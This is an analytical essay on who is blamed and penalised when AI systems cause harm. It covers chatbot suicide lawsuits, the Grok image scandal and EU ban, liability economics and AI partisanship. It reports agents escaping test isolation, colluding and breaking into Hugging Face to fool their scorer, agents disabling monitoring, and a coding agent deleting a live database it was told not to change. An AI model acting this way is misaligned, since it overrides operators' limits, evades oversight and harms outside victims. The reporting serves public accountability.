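Users can be at fault too. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they instead had a machine report the rolls and set its goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, only 12 to 16 per cent chose full honesty. A vague instruction let them profit from cheating without asking for it. A person who tells an agent to raise sales by any means may deserve much of the blame for what it does.

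### How companies move the blame

Companies often hold users responsible. Maitra and colleagues quote OpenAI's Sam Altman telling the Senate that the company wanted to give adults freedom and "trust them to be responsible with the tool". OpenAI cited a teenager's "misuse" of ChatGPT when his parents sued over his suicide, and Elon Musk warned that users who made illegal images with Grok would face consequences. Some users set out to cause harm and deserve blame for it, but developers are also at fault for misuse they could have foreseen and easily prevented.

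People also blame the model. Tom's Hardware called Claude a "rogue AI" after it deleted William Baude's lecture notes, and the word "rogue" suggests a machine that broke away from its makers. The word partly fits the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, because nobody had told them to, but OpenAI had built the agents and was supposed to keep them isolated. Nissenbaum compares blaming a computer with blaming the bullet in a shooting. The comparison fits modern agents a little less well, because they choose between courses of action, but punishing an agent still wouldn't compensate anyone.

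Calling a model human-like doesn't necessarily make people angrier at it. When Bigman and colleagues described a hiring algorithm as having its own tastes and opinions, people rated it 13 points more prejudiced on a 100-point scale but were no more outraged.

A company can also decline to blame its model. In July 2025 an AI coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database after he had told it to change nothing. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called this unacceptable, and the company began separating customers' test databases from their live ones. That is a fairly ordinary engineering fix, which suggests that Replit could have prevented the loss.

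When several companies are involved, each can blame its supplier. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list of 15 books, 10 of which did not exist. The newspaper said it had bought the supplement containing the list from King Features, a syndication company. King Features said the freelance writer, Marco Buscaglia, had broken its rules by using AI, and stopped working with him. Buscaglia accepted the blame, but the two companies that sold and printed the list should also have checked it.

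Companies sometimes blame governments for not making rules. They have a point when a careful company would lose business to careless ones, and the National Transportation Safety Board did fault Arizona's oversight after the Tempe crash. The complaint is less persuasive from a company that has opposed proposed rules, as OpenAI did with California's SB 1047. Companies can also take precautions that no law requires.

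Air Canada tried to blame both its chatbot and its customer. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline refused to pay because its real policy ruled out claims after travel. It argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said and that the chatbot had given Moffatt a link to the correct policy.

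In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal interpreted the airline's defence as suggesting that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the airline's website against another. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

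The tribunal didn't need to know why the chatbot had made the mistake, because Air Canada had put the chatbot on its website and let it speak to customers. The case shows how the objection to Matthias's responsibility gap works in practice. However, the ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the case was simple because the customer had dealt with only one company. A claim against the chatbot's developer would have been much harder to settle.

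### Why politicians avoid blame

R. Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians care more about avoiding blame than about earning credit. Voters react more strongly to losses than to gains, so a policy that helps many people a little and hurts a few badly can lose more votes than it wins. Weaver listed several ways politicians protect themselves, including keeping awkward choices off the agenda, passing them to somebody else, finding a scapegoat, and joining the winning side once it is clear. Many senators seem to have joined the winning side when the Senate voted 99 to 1 against blocking state AI laws.

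Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, behaved much as Weaver would predict. In 2016 he publicly welcomed Uber's self-driving cars to the state and mocked California for regulating them. About a week after Herzberg's death, he suspended the company's tests and accused it of failing to put public safety first. He may well have been right about Uber, but his state had let it test with little oversight.

The theory predicts that after a serious AI accident, officials will quickly condemn the developer and call executives to a hearing. It also predicts that they will prefer to say the company broke existing rules or ignored good practice, because a gap in the law would be partly their own fault. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, did something like this when he pointed to existing security practices after the agents' escapes in 2026. His explanation may still have been correct, even if it was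 convenient.

Fear of blame also gives officials a reason to dislike licensing. An official who approves a model shares the blame if it later does harm, while one who only requires the company to publish a safety plan can say that the company broke its promise. This might help explain why American states have chosen disclosure over approval, but companies also lobbied for disclosure, so it is hard to tell the two causes apart. Once a licensing agency exists, the same fear could make it too strict, because the victims of a model it approved would be easier to identify than the people who would have benefited from one it refused.

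Fear of blame could still lead politicians to prevent accidents, even though Healy and Malhotra found that voters give them little credit for it. For that to work, it would have to be clear afterwards who had ignored a warning, and official inquiries often avoid saying so. Thompson criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for declining to judge any individual. One of its chairmen later explained that a list of culprits "would have blown the commission apart". A bipartisan inquiry into an AI disaster would face the same choice. If it named nobody, the next official to receive a warning would have less reason to act on it.

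## What penalties and rules have followed model misbehaviour?

After a model harms someone, the first response is usually a change to the product by its developer, often within days of the story becoming public. New laws have taken between seven months and nearly two years, and have mostly dealt with the particular harm rather than with how developers build and test models. Courts have been slower still, and the best-known lawsuits either ended in secret settlements or are a long way from a verdict.

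### Chatbots and the deaths of young users

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker that October, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). She also sued the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had rehired both men.

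Character.AI argued that its chatbot's words were speech protected by the American constitution. In May 2025 the judge declined to accept that argument at that early stage and let Garcia treat the app as a product with a defective design. This increased the company's legal risk, because under strict product liability a maker can owe damages for a defect even if it took reasonable care.

Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and four others. They did not disclose the terms, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google, Character.AI Move Toward Settling Teen Harm Lawsuits*. Nobody outside the cases knows what the families received, or how much of it came from Google, which can afford far more than a startup. The settlement spared Garcia a trial, but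 no jury decided whether the design was at fault, and other developers learned little about what a similar death would cost them.

The leading case against OpenAI is ongoing. Adam Raine, who was 16, killed himself in April 2025, and on 26 August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in them, according to an encyclopedia entry on *Raine v. OpenAI*. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes one of their better arguments, that OpenAI already blocked users who asked for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm. If that is right, OpenAI can't easily claim that it had no way to intervene. OpenAI has instead blamed Adam's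 misuse of ChatGPT.

Other families have also sued. In January 2026, a San Francisco judge grouped 13 suits against OpenAI so that they could share evidence, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By July there were about two dozen suits, and the families' lawyers expected at least 50. Swift (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the litigation could last for years. The court approved the lead lawyers only in August.

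State governments have also started to sue OpenAI. Florida was the first, on 1 June 2026, and named Altman personally. It is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). Eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that many of the claims resemble ones that states had just settled with Meta over teenagers and social media. The lawyers could copy those earlier claims, which helps explain how eight states could file at once.

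The companies made changes long before any court ordered them to. OpenAI published a post about improving its safeguards on the day the Raines sued, and introduced parental controls a month later. Character.AI announced new safety features when Garcia sued, and in November 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, a large concession for an app popular with teenagers. It is hard to tell whether these changes have saved lives, because suicide is rare and has many causes.

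In October 2025, California passed SB 243, one of the first laws on companion chatbots. Companies that run these chatbots must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users, including referring them to crisis services. If a company knows a user is a child, it must tell the child that they are talking to a machine and remind them every three hours. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000, a right that California's frontier model law, SB 53, doesn't give.

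Garcia had campaigned for the bill, and the Raines' allegations had been widely reported by the time it reached Governor Gavin Newsom. He signed it, but on the same day he vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept children away from companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm. He thought AB 1064 might amount to a ban on children using companion chatbots.

### Grok's images and the European ban

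In January 2026 people used Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, to make thousands of nude or sexualised images of real people, including children. The company's usage policy forbade pornographic images of real people, so this was model misbehaviour even though users asked for the images. Many victims found out quickly, because users made the images in public replies to women's photographs.

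Musk blamed the users. X first limited image generation to paying subscribers, then said in the middle of the month that Grok would no longer undress real people in images.

European legislators were already amending the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, so they could respond by adding a ban on "nudification". The Omnibus came into force in July, and the ban has applied since 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) discusses the ban alongside the outcry over Grok, though campaigners had complained about specialised nudification apps for years.

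The EU ban covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without explicit consent, as well as child sexual abuse material. Faisal (2026) explains in *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* that companies risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

The EU ban on AI nudification apps matters for alignment mainly because it places a duty on general-purpose models. Providers can't put an AI system on the European market unless it has adequate technical safeguards against making such material, such as detection of abusive requests, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026). The developer of a chatbot like Grok therefore has to make it refuse something that some users want. In the United States, the federal Take It Down Act of May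 2025 punishes people who publish these images and makes platforms remove them within 48 hours, but it doesn't require developers to stop their models from making them.

The European ban may be hard to enforce. A week before it began to apply, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper arrangements for enforcing it. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found nine of the ten most popular nudification sites still available on 3 December, one day after the ban began to apply. That is too soon to judge the law, but small websites that can move abroad are harder to police than X, which has European offices and advertisers. The ban also does not cover images that people made in January, so those victims have to rely on other laws for compensation.

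### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. The models had fewer safeguards than the versions it sells. Agents running on them escaped the isolated computers meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

OpenAI later let three outside researchers investigate, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to work alone had been communicating, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer, rather than to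 steal the answers. None of this improved their scores, because OpenAI's scorer didn't run the check they were trying to evade.

The direct damage was limited. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, and OpenAI said its own customers were unaffected. But hundreds of agents had attacked an outside company for days before OpenAI understood what they were doing.

OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, the company called the break-in a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and emphasised that agents could now take dangerous actions "that no human directed". This is close to Matthias's idea of a responsibility gap.

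The rest of the post makes that hard to believe. OpenAI admitted that in late May an internal team had noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. The company used monitoring software on many other training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but had not switched it on for these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

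OpenAI then locked away the research model most responsible, paused some training, and required monitoring during tests and training in which its more capable models use tools. Staff who receive the most serious alerts must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In late August, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. No law required these changes, so OpenAI can reverse them without anyone's permission.

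Politicians reacted fairly quickly. Ogles (2026), who chaired the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, sent Altman a polite letter ten days after the announcement. On 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published an angrier letter about evidence that the agents had done more than OpenAI had disclosed and reports that the company had restricted independent auditing. A day later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) revealed that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry. He called it "reckless" that OpenAI had not acted more drastically once researchers knew the agents had gone rogue, and gave Altman until 1 October to answer 16 questions. A Senate subcommittee can demand documents and embarrass executives, but it can't fine a company. Senate talks on a wider safety bill also stalled in September.

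A group of state attorneys general also demanded answers from OpenAI. The experimental model was for internal use only, although the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes OpenAI as having "released" it. A government power to block the release of dangerous models would therefore not have applied. SB 53 does cover internal models, but mainly by requiring confidential risk summaries.

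On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He blames a company culture that put growth ahead of safety. Bonta also writes that, by OpenAI's own account, it learned of the loss of control from Hugging Face. But according to OpenAI's August post, its security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July and the company then notified Hugging Face.

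OpenAI replied that California was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). METR had documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across the major companies, which supports OpenAI's claim that the problem is widespread. But that is a weak excuse for a company whose agents had broken into someone else's servers.

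California wants the court to order changes, make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations, and impose a penalty of $2,500 per violation on each of two defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If each of the roughly 80 losses of control that OpenAI has admitted counted as one violation, the penalties would total about $400,000, a trivial sum for the company. OpenAI's promises about safety could lead to far larger penalties than the attack itself if the court finds that they misled the public and counts them as violations. In 2022 a Californian appeal court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under similar laws, because the company had misled people about its pelvic implants in a very large number of separate communications.

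### Do identifiable victims bring rules faster?

The cases seem to support the theory that politicians make rules when they can meet the victims and hesitate when the danger is spread over everyone.

| | Chatbot deaths | Grok images | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | February 2024 and April 2025 | January 2026 | July 2026 |
| Developer's first response | Promised safeguards on the day of each lawsuit | Restricted the feature within about two weeks | Tightened testing within weeks |
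| First new law that followed | California, about 20 months after the first death | EU, about 7 months later | None after nearly 5 months |
| Penalties by early December 2026 | Settlements on secret terms | Ban too new and doesn't cover the January images | California's suit pending |

The last column covers only five months, so it is too early to conclude that the break-in will produce no law. Five months after Setzer died, his mother had not yet sued, and the European ban was not yet in force five months after the Grok images.

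Officials used their existing powers faster over the break-in than over deaths blamed on ChatGPT. California sued about four months after the break-in, whereas Florida sued nine months after the Raines made their allegations public and more than a year after Adam's death. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had admitted that its agents were responsible for the break-in but disputes that ChatGPT caused anyone's death. Hawley's two inquiries started at a similar pace. He demanded documents from OpenAI on 18 September 2025, two days after bereaved parents testified to the Senate and about three weeks after the Raines sued (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed Over Risks to Teen Safety After Senate Testimony* (2025)). He had a head start because he had opened an investigation into Meta's chatbots that August. His letter about Hugging Face came seven weeks after OpenAI's announcement.

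New legislation is a better test of the theory, and it offers some evidence for it. In January 2026, during the outcry over Grok, the US Senate passed a bill by unanimous consent that would let people sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves. In September, Senator John Kennedy sought unanimous consent for a bill on a shutdown mechanism in advanced models, but one senator objected. Both bills were short, but the first protected people every senator could picture. The deepfake bill still needed House approval, however, and the House had let it lapse after the Senate passed it in 2024.

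California's record supports the theory less well. SB 53, about catastrophes that haven't happened, and SB 243, about chatbots that had already been linked to deaths, both began in early 2025. Newsom signed SB 53 first and SB 243 two weeks later. But SB 53 was a second attempt, and counting from the introduction of the first, SB 1047, it took nearly 20 months, compared with about nine for SB 243.

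How hard a rule is to write may also matter. A legislator can say which images a model must not make, or what a chatbot must do when a child mentions suicide. Preventing another Hugging Face incident is harder, because somebody has to decide how isolated a test must be, which agents need monitoring and who may stop a run. European legislators also happened to have an unfinished bill to which they could add their ban. A loss of control that killed several people would probably lead to a law quickly, but the law might still be bad if nobody had worked out what it should require.

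The break-in had an identifiable victim of a kind in Hugging Face, a well-known company. Psychologists have found that people give more to help a named person than to help people described only by statistics, though the average effect in these experiments is very small, and a company inspires less sympathy than a child. Having an outside victim may still have added to the alarm. In *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, digitalspirits points out that little about the hack was new. Agents had escaped their test environments before without causing nearly as much alarm. The break-in had more of the features of a focusing event, including a date, a target and a company that could complain.

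### Would larger penalties make developers safer?

The economist and legal scholar Steven Shavell showed in "The Judgment Proof Problem" (1986) why the threat of paying damages can fail to make a company careful. A company can't pay more than it has, so it has no financial reason to care about the part of a harm that exceeds its assets.

In his model, a company chooses how much to spend on care, *x*. The probability of harm, *p(x)*, falls as it spends more. If the harm is *h* and the company's assets are *a*, the company chooses *x* to minimise

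*x + p(x) × min(h, a)*,

where min(*h*, *a*) means the smaller of the two. Society would want it to minimise *x + p(x) × h*, which counts all of the harm. The two are the same as long as the company can pay for whatever it does.

Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets could spend $200 million on precautions that would cut the risk of a $100 billion disaster from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The expected harm to society would fall from $1 billion to $500 million, so the precautions would be worth their cost. But the developer can lose at most $10 billion, so its own expected loss would fall only from $100 million to $50 million. It would decline to take the precautions because they would cost it more than they saved.

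Under this rule, the precautions would make financial sense only for a developer with more than $40 billion in assets. Google's parent company has far more than that, but a startup doesn't.

The rule in this example is strict liability. Negligence, under which a company pays only if it was careless, does a little better here. A developer that took the precautions would owe nothing after a disaster, so spending $200 million on them would avoid its whole expected loss, which is 1 per cent of its assets. That is worthwhile for any developer with more than $20 billion in assets, but the $10 billion company would still decline. Strict liability, which some people hope the next Congress will adopt, may therefore not always make companies more careful. But to apply negligence, a court must know which precautions were reasonable, and experts don't yet agree on that for frontier models.

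Companies may also escape liability because nobody can prove what happened. If a rich developer expected only a 30 per cent chance of being held liable for the $100 billion disaster, the precautions would save it $150 million in expected liability, less than they cost, and it too would decline them. It would take them only if it expected at least a 40 per cent chance. In an earlier article, "Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety" (1984), Shavell argued that rules set in advance work better than lawsuits when companies can't pay for the harm or are likely to avoid being sued, and that lawsuits work better when companies know much more about the risks than regulators do. Frontier AI has all of these features, so the theory favours using both rules and lawsuits.

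A fine for skipping precautions, whether or not a disaster follows, can fill the gap. The $10 billion developer would need to face an expected fine of at least $150 million. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is far too low, even if the state caught every violation. A fine on the scale of those under the European nudification ban, 7 per cent of turnover, would be $700 million for a company with $10 billion in turnover. That would be enough if the chance of being caught were just over one in five.

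Compulsory insurance is another possibility. An insurer that had to cover the whole harm would charge about $500 million less for the safer model, if it could check the precautions. But an insurer willing to cover $100 billion would be hard to find. American nuclear plants must carry insurance and pay into a shared fund after an accident, and together these cover only about $16 billion.

All these figures assume that the developer knows the risk and how much its precautions would reduce it, but nobody can measure a 1 per cent chance of an AI disaster. The model also leaves out companies' concerns other than damages. OpenAI stopped valuable training runs without having lost a case, perhaps because it feared for its reputation, its staff or its next model. Florida's decision to sue Altman personally might make an executive more careful than a suit against the company alone would.

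Liability should work best in the lawsuits over young people's deaths, since OpenAI or Google could easily afford even a very large award, someone has a strong reason to sue, and the conversations record what the chatbot wrote. None of these conditions holds for the disasters that worry alignment researchers most.

### Does blame punish honesty?

Penalties can also make companies hide their failures, a problem aviation dealt with half a century ago. In Shavell's terms, a developer that can't cheaply reduce the chance of harm may still reduce its chance of being caught.

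In December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Washington misunderstood how low they could fly and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the FAA handed the scheme to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots.

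Pilots, controllers and others now send NASA reports of mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes their names and publishes the lessons. The FAA can't use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. It waives the penalty for a violation only if the violation was accidental and the pilot reported it within ten days. Airlines must report accidents, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates them, and victims can still sue. Courts can't admit the board's conclusions about the cause in suits for damages, so the board can describe a mistake without deciding a case.

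AI incident reporting copies only the confidentiality of aviation reporting. Reports under SB 53 are confidential, but a company that reports its own mistake has no guarantee of avoiding a penalty. It isn't clear that OpenAI had to report the break-in, because nobody was hurt and the law counts a model's deception only where it makes a catastrophe more likely. An AI near miss like the one United's pilots had could easily fall outside the reporting requirement.

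OpenAI's experience since July suggests that publishing failures exposes a company to further criticism and legal action. After its first announcement, AI executives pressed it for more details, Fortune (2026) reported. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow News that the announcement was public relations first and an admission second (*Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*). When OpenAI published its long technical report, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with the missed warnings that OpenAI had disclosed in it. Hawley based his inquiry on OpenAI's findings and complained about what it had redacted. Bonta's complaint also uses later publications, including OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after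 the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

OpenAI is a poor example of a company punished for its honesty, though a lawyer at another AI company could reasonably conclude that it is safer to publish less. Hugging Face had revealed the intrusion on 16 July, five days before OpenAI admitted its part, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret. If California's allegations are true, OpenAI was in trouble partly for withholding information. The state alleges that the company told investigators about more than 80 losses of control but had made only 27 public, and that it answered subpoenas mostly with blog posts and redacted documents.

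Anthropic had reported similar escapes by its own agents, according to The Decoder, but California's complaint names only OpenAI. This is weak evidence that companies can admit to incidents without being sued, at least when there is no outside victim.

The 50 or so incidents that OpenAI had not made public are a better test of incentives, because outsiders might never have learned of them. A confidential scheme could collect such reports and warn other developers, much as NASA does with reports from pilots. Lawsuits over misleading safety claims may have the wrong effect, since a company can avoid the charge by promising less instead of telling the public more about its failures.

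Aviation's scheme wouldn't transfer perfectly to AI. It protects individuals who make honest mistakes, and pilots have an unusually good reason to want the lessons known, because they can die in a crash too. OpenAI decided as a company to run dangerous tests without its usual monitoring, which is more like an airline skipping an inspection than a pilot misreading a chart. The FAA does offer airlines leniency if they report their own violations, but this went badly wrong in 2007, when Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft and an FAA supervisor let it keep flying them. Southwest later paid a $7.5 million penalty. Leniency for AI companies would therefore need conditions, such as fixing the problem promptly and letting someone else check.

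Voluntary investigations have a related weakness. Wijk and colleagues had to let OpenAI redact non-public information from their report, although they wrote that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it. To their credit, they also disclosed that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stood by their findings. The safety board has less reason to worry about this risk because it can investigate a crash without an airline's invitation.

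## Is AI safety becoming a party issue, and does that stop people cooperating?

American voters in both parties want the government to keep AI under human control, in almost equal numbers. Their leaders have started to disagree much more loudly, especially since September 2026, when President Trump called fears about AI a hoax and blamed Democrats for stoking them. Most Republican voters had not adopted his view by the end of that month. If they do, the chances of passing will fall most for laws and treaties that need votes from both parties.

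### How far apart are the parties?

Democrats and Republicans barely differ on the most popular safety measures. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute found that 84 per cent of Democrats and 83 per cent of Republicans thought companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. In the same survey, 82 per cent of Democrats and 77 per cent of Republicans preferred mandatory standards to no regulation. The survey's widest gap was 11 points, over export controls to keep AI from hostile countries, with Republicans more in favour. *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, July 2026) reported strong support in both parties for a federal agency to regulate AI.

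Most of the gaps between the parties in the institute's survey are too small for it to measure. It included about 340 Republicans, and if it included a similar number of Democrats, chance could produce a gap of seven or eight points. The parties also can't differ much on questions where nearly everyone agrees.

The gaps between Democrats and Republicans are much larger on other questions. Labow reports that 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar gap over how serious the risks are. The widest gap comes from *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, which asked about the president by name.

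| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't build smarter-than-human AI until companies can control it (AI Policy Institute, June) | 84% | 83% | 1 |
| Prefer mandatory standards to no regulation (AI Policy Institute, June) | 82% | 77% | 5 |
| Put safety ahead of innovation (*Trump and AI*, September) | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| AI is developing too quickly (Labow, September) | 76% | 54% | 22 |
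| AI's risks are very serious (YouGov, September) | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI (*Trump and AI*, September) | 4% | 40% | 36 |

The table suggests that Republicans are less alarmed than Democrats but want much the same precautions. It doesn't show whether Trump's attacks drove the parties apart between June and September, because the questions differ and nobody seems to have asked the same one before and after the attacks.

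Donald Trump's voters and Kamala Harris's seem to differ less in what they fear from AI than in what they would give up to prevent it. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and competing with China, and Democrats to limiting environmental harm. A Politico poll that month found that 63 per cent of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, reports that they were split over whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries, and that Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*, add that 17 per cent of Trump's voters thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, the same share as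 among Harris's voters.

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. In a 2021 Pew Research Center survey, 45 per cent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 31 per cent of Democrats. By 2025, the share was about half in both parties. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, Democrats were more concerned than Republicans, by 61 per cent to 52. This last comparison uses two different pollsters, so it may exaggerate the change, but concern appears to have grown in both parties and much faster among Democrats.

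Neither party has a settled advantage with voters on AI yet. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, describes a New York Times/Siena poll in which voters trusted Republicans over Democrats on AI by 42 per cent to 40, a lead well within the margin of error. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant advantage for Democrats. In the AP-NORC poll that Labow describes, 39 per cent of people rejected both parties when given that option. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party would handle AI better.

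### Two pictures of Congress

Newsweek rated members of Congress from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster) and found the parties' averages close on safety, regulation, national security, and jobs and the economy. The exception was data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. On national security the averages were 4.4 and 3.9, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), so the gap was less than a third of that on data centres.

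A reporter for NOTUS, a Washington news site, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, which sorts 256 members by their statements and bills. Nearly 70 per cent of the Republicans seemed generally positive about AI, and nearly 60 per cent of the Democrats seemed generally critical. Fewer than 15 per cent of either group took the other party's usual position.

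Much of the disagreement probably comes from the exercises measuring different things. The NOTUS sorting counts a Republican who wants more pipelines and power stations for AI as positive, whether or not that member would require safety tests. Its labels also changed easily. When the reporter emailed members to check them, worried Democratic staff asked for changes, and about a dozen Democrats moved from "critical" to "mixed". Only one Republican office asked for a change, to make clear that its boss was very positive. Republicans seem comfortable being known for liking AI, while many Democrats don't want their party to be seen as opposing it.

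Some members of Congress in both parties take artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental work) seriously, but not always because they fear catastrophe. For *What Washington Says About AGI*, a forum post, one AI model collected members' public statements and another scored them. The post lists about 20 members who took AGI seriously: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Bernie Sanders. It describes six of the Republicans as concerned only or mostly with beating China, compared with one of the Democrats, Elissa Slotkin of Michigan. The scores are noisy, and the model found nothing substantial from 151 members, so this is a rough guide to a small group.

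### "Woke AI" and "doomers"

Trump has given his supporters several reasons to see AI safety as a Democratic cause. In July 2025 he signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requiring agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Somebody has to choose the values a model follows, and conservatives may reasonably suspect that the staff of Californian companies don't share theirs. But developers use much the same training to shape how a model discusses race as they do to stop it from helping someone make a weapon, so people who learn to distrust the first use may come to distrust the second.

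Anthropic has faced the worst of the partisan attacks. In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused the company of using fear to get regulations that would benefit it. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products and called it a "radical left, woke company", the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Someone who heard only Trump's insult would have learned which side Anthropic was on, but not that the dispute was about what a customer may do with a model. That question has little to do with whether the model obeys its developer.

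The attacks broadened in September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. Trump criticised him in response (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Slams Anthropic CEO Who Sounded Alarm About AI Threats*). *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu 2026) reports that Trump put fears of AI in the same category as climate change, his impeachments and the Russia investigation. Sacks had described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. *Media Monitor* noted that Trump also ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI", so a speaker's choice of term could start to show their loyalties.

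This is tribal framing, which presents an issue as a contest between groups so that a person's position shows which group they belong to. It had not worked very well by mid-September. In the *Trump and AI* poll, taken just after the hoax posts, 77 per cent of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40 per cent approved of his handling of AI and 42 per cent were unsure. However, the message had had only a day or two to spread, and Republicans who were unsure could still adopt Trump's view later.

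Some Republican politicians distanced themselves from Trump on AI. Hashim and colleagues quote Mike Rogers, the party's Senate candidate in Michigan, saying "we must slow down development of AI". Senator Susan Collins of Maine wanted to balance AI's promise against its risks. In Colorado, a group that Trump had funded attacked a Democrat for supporting data centres. Rogers and Collins both lost in November, but Republicans lost nearly everywhere that year, so it is hard to tell whether breaking with Trump hurt them.

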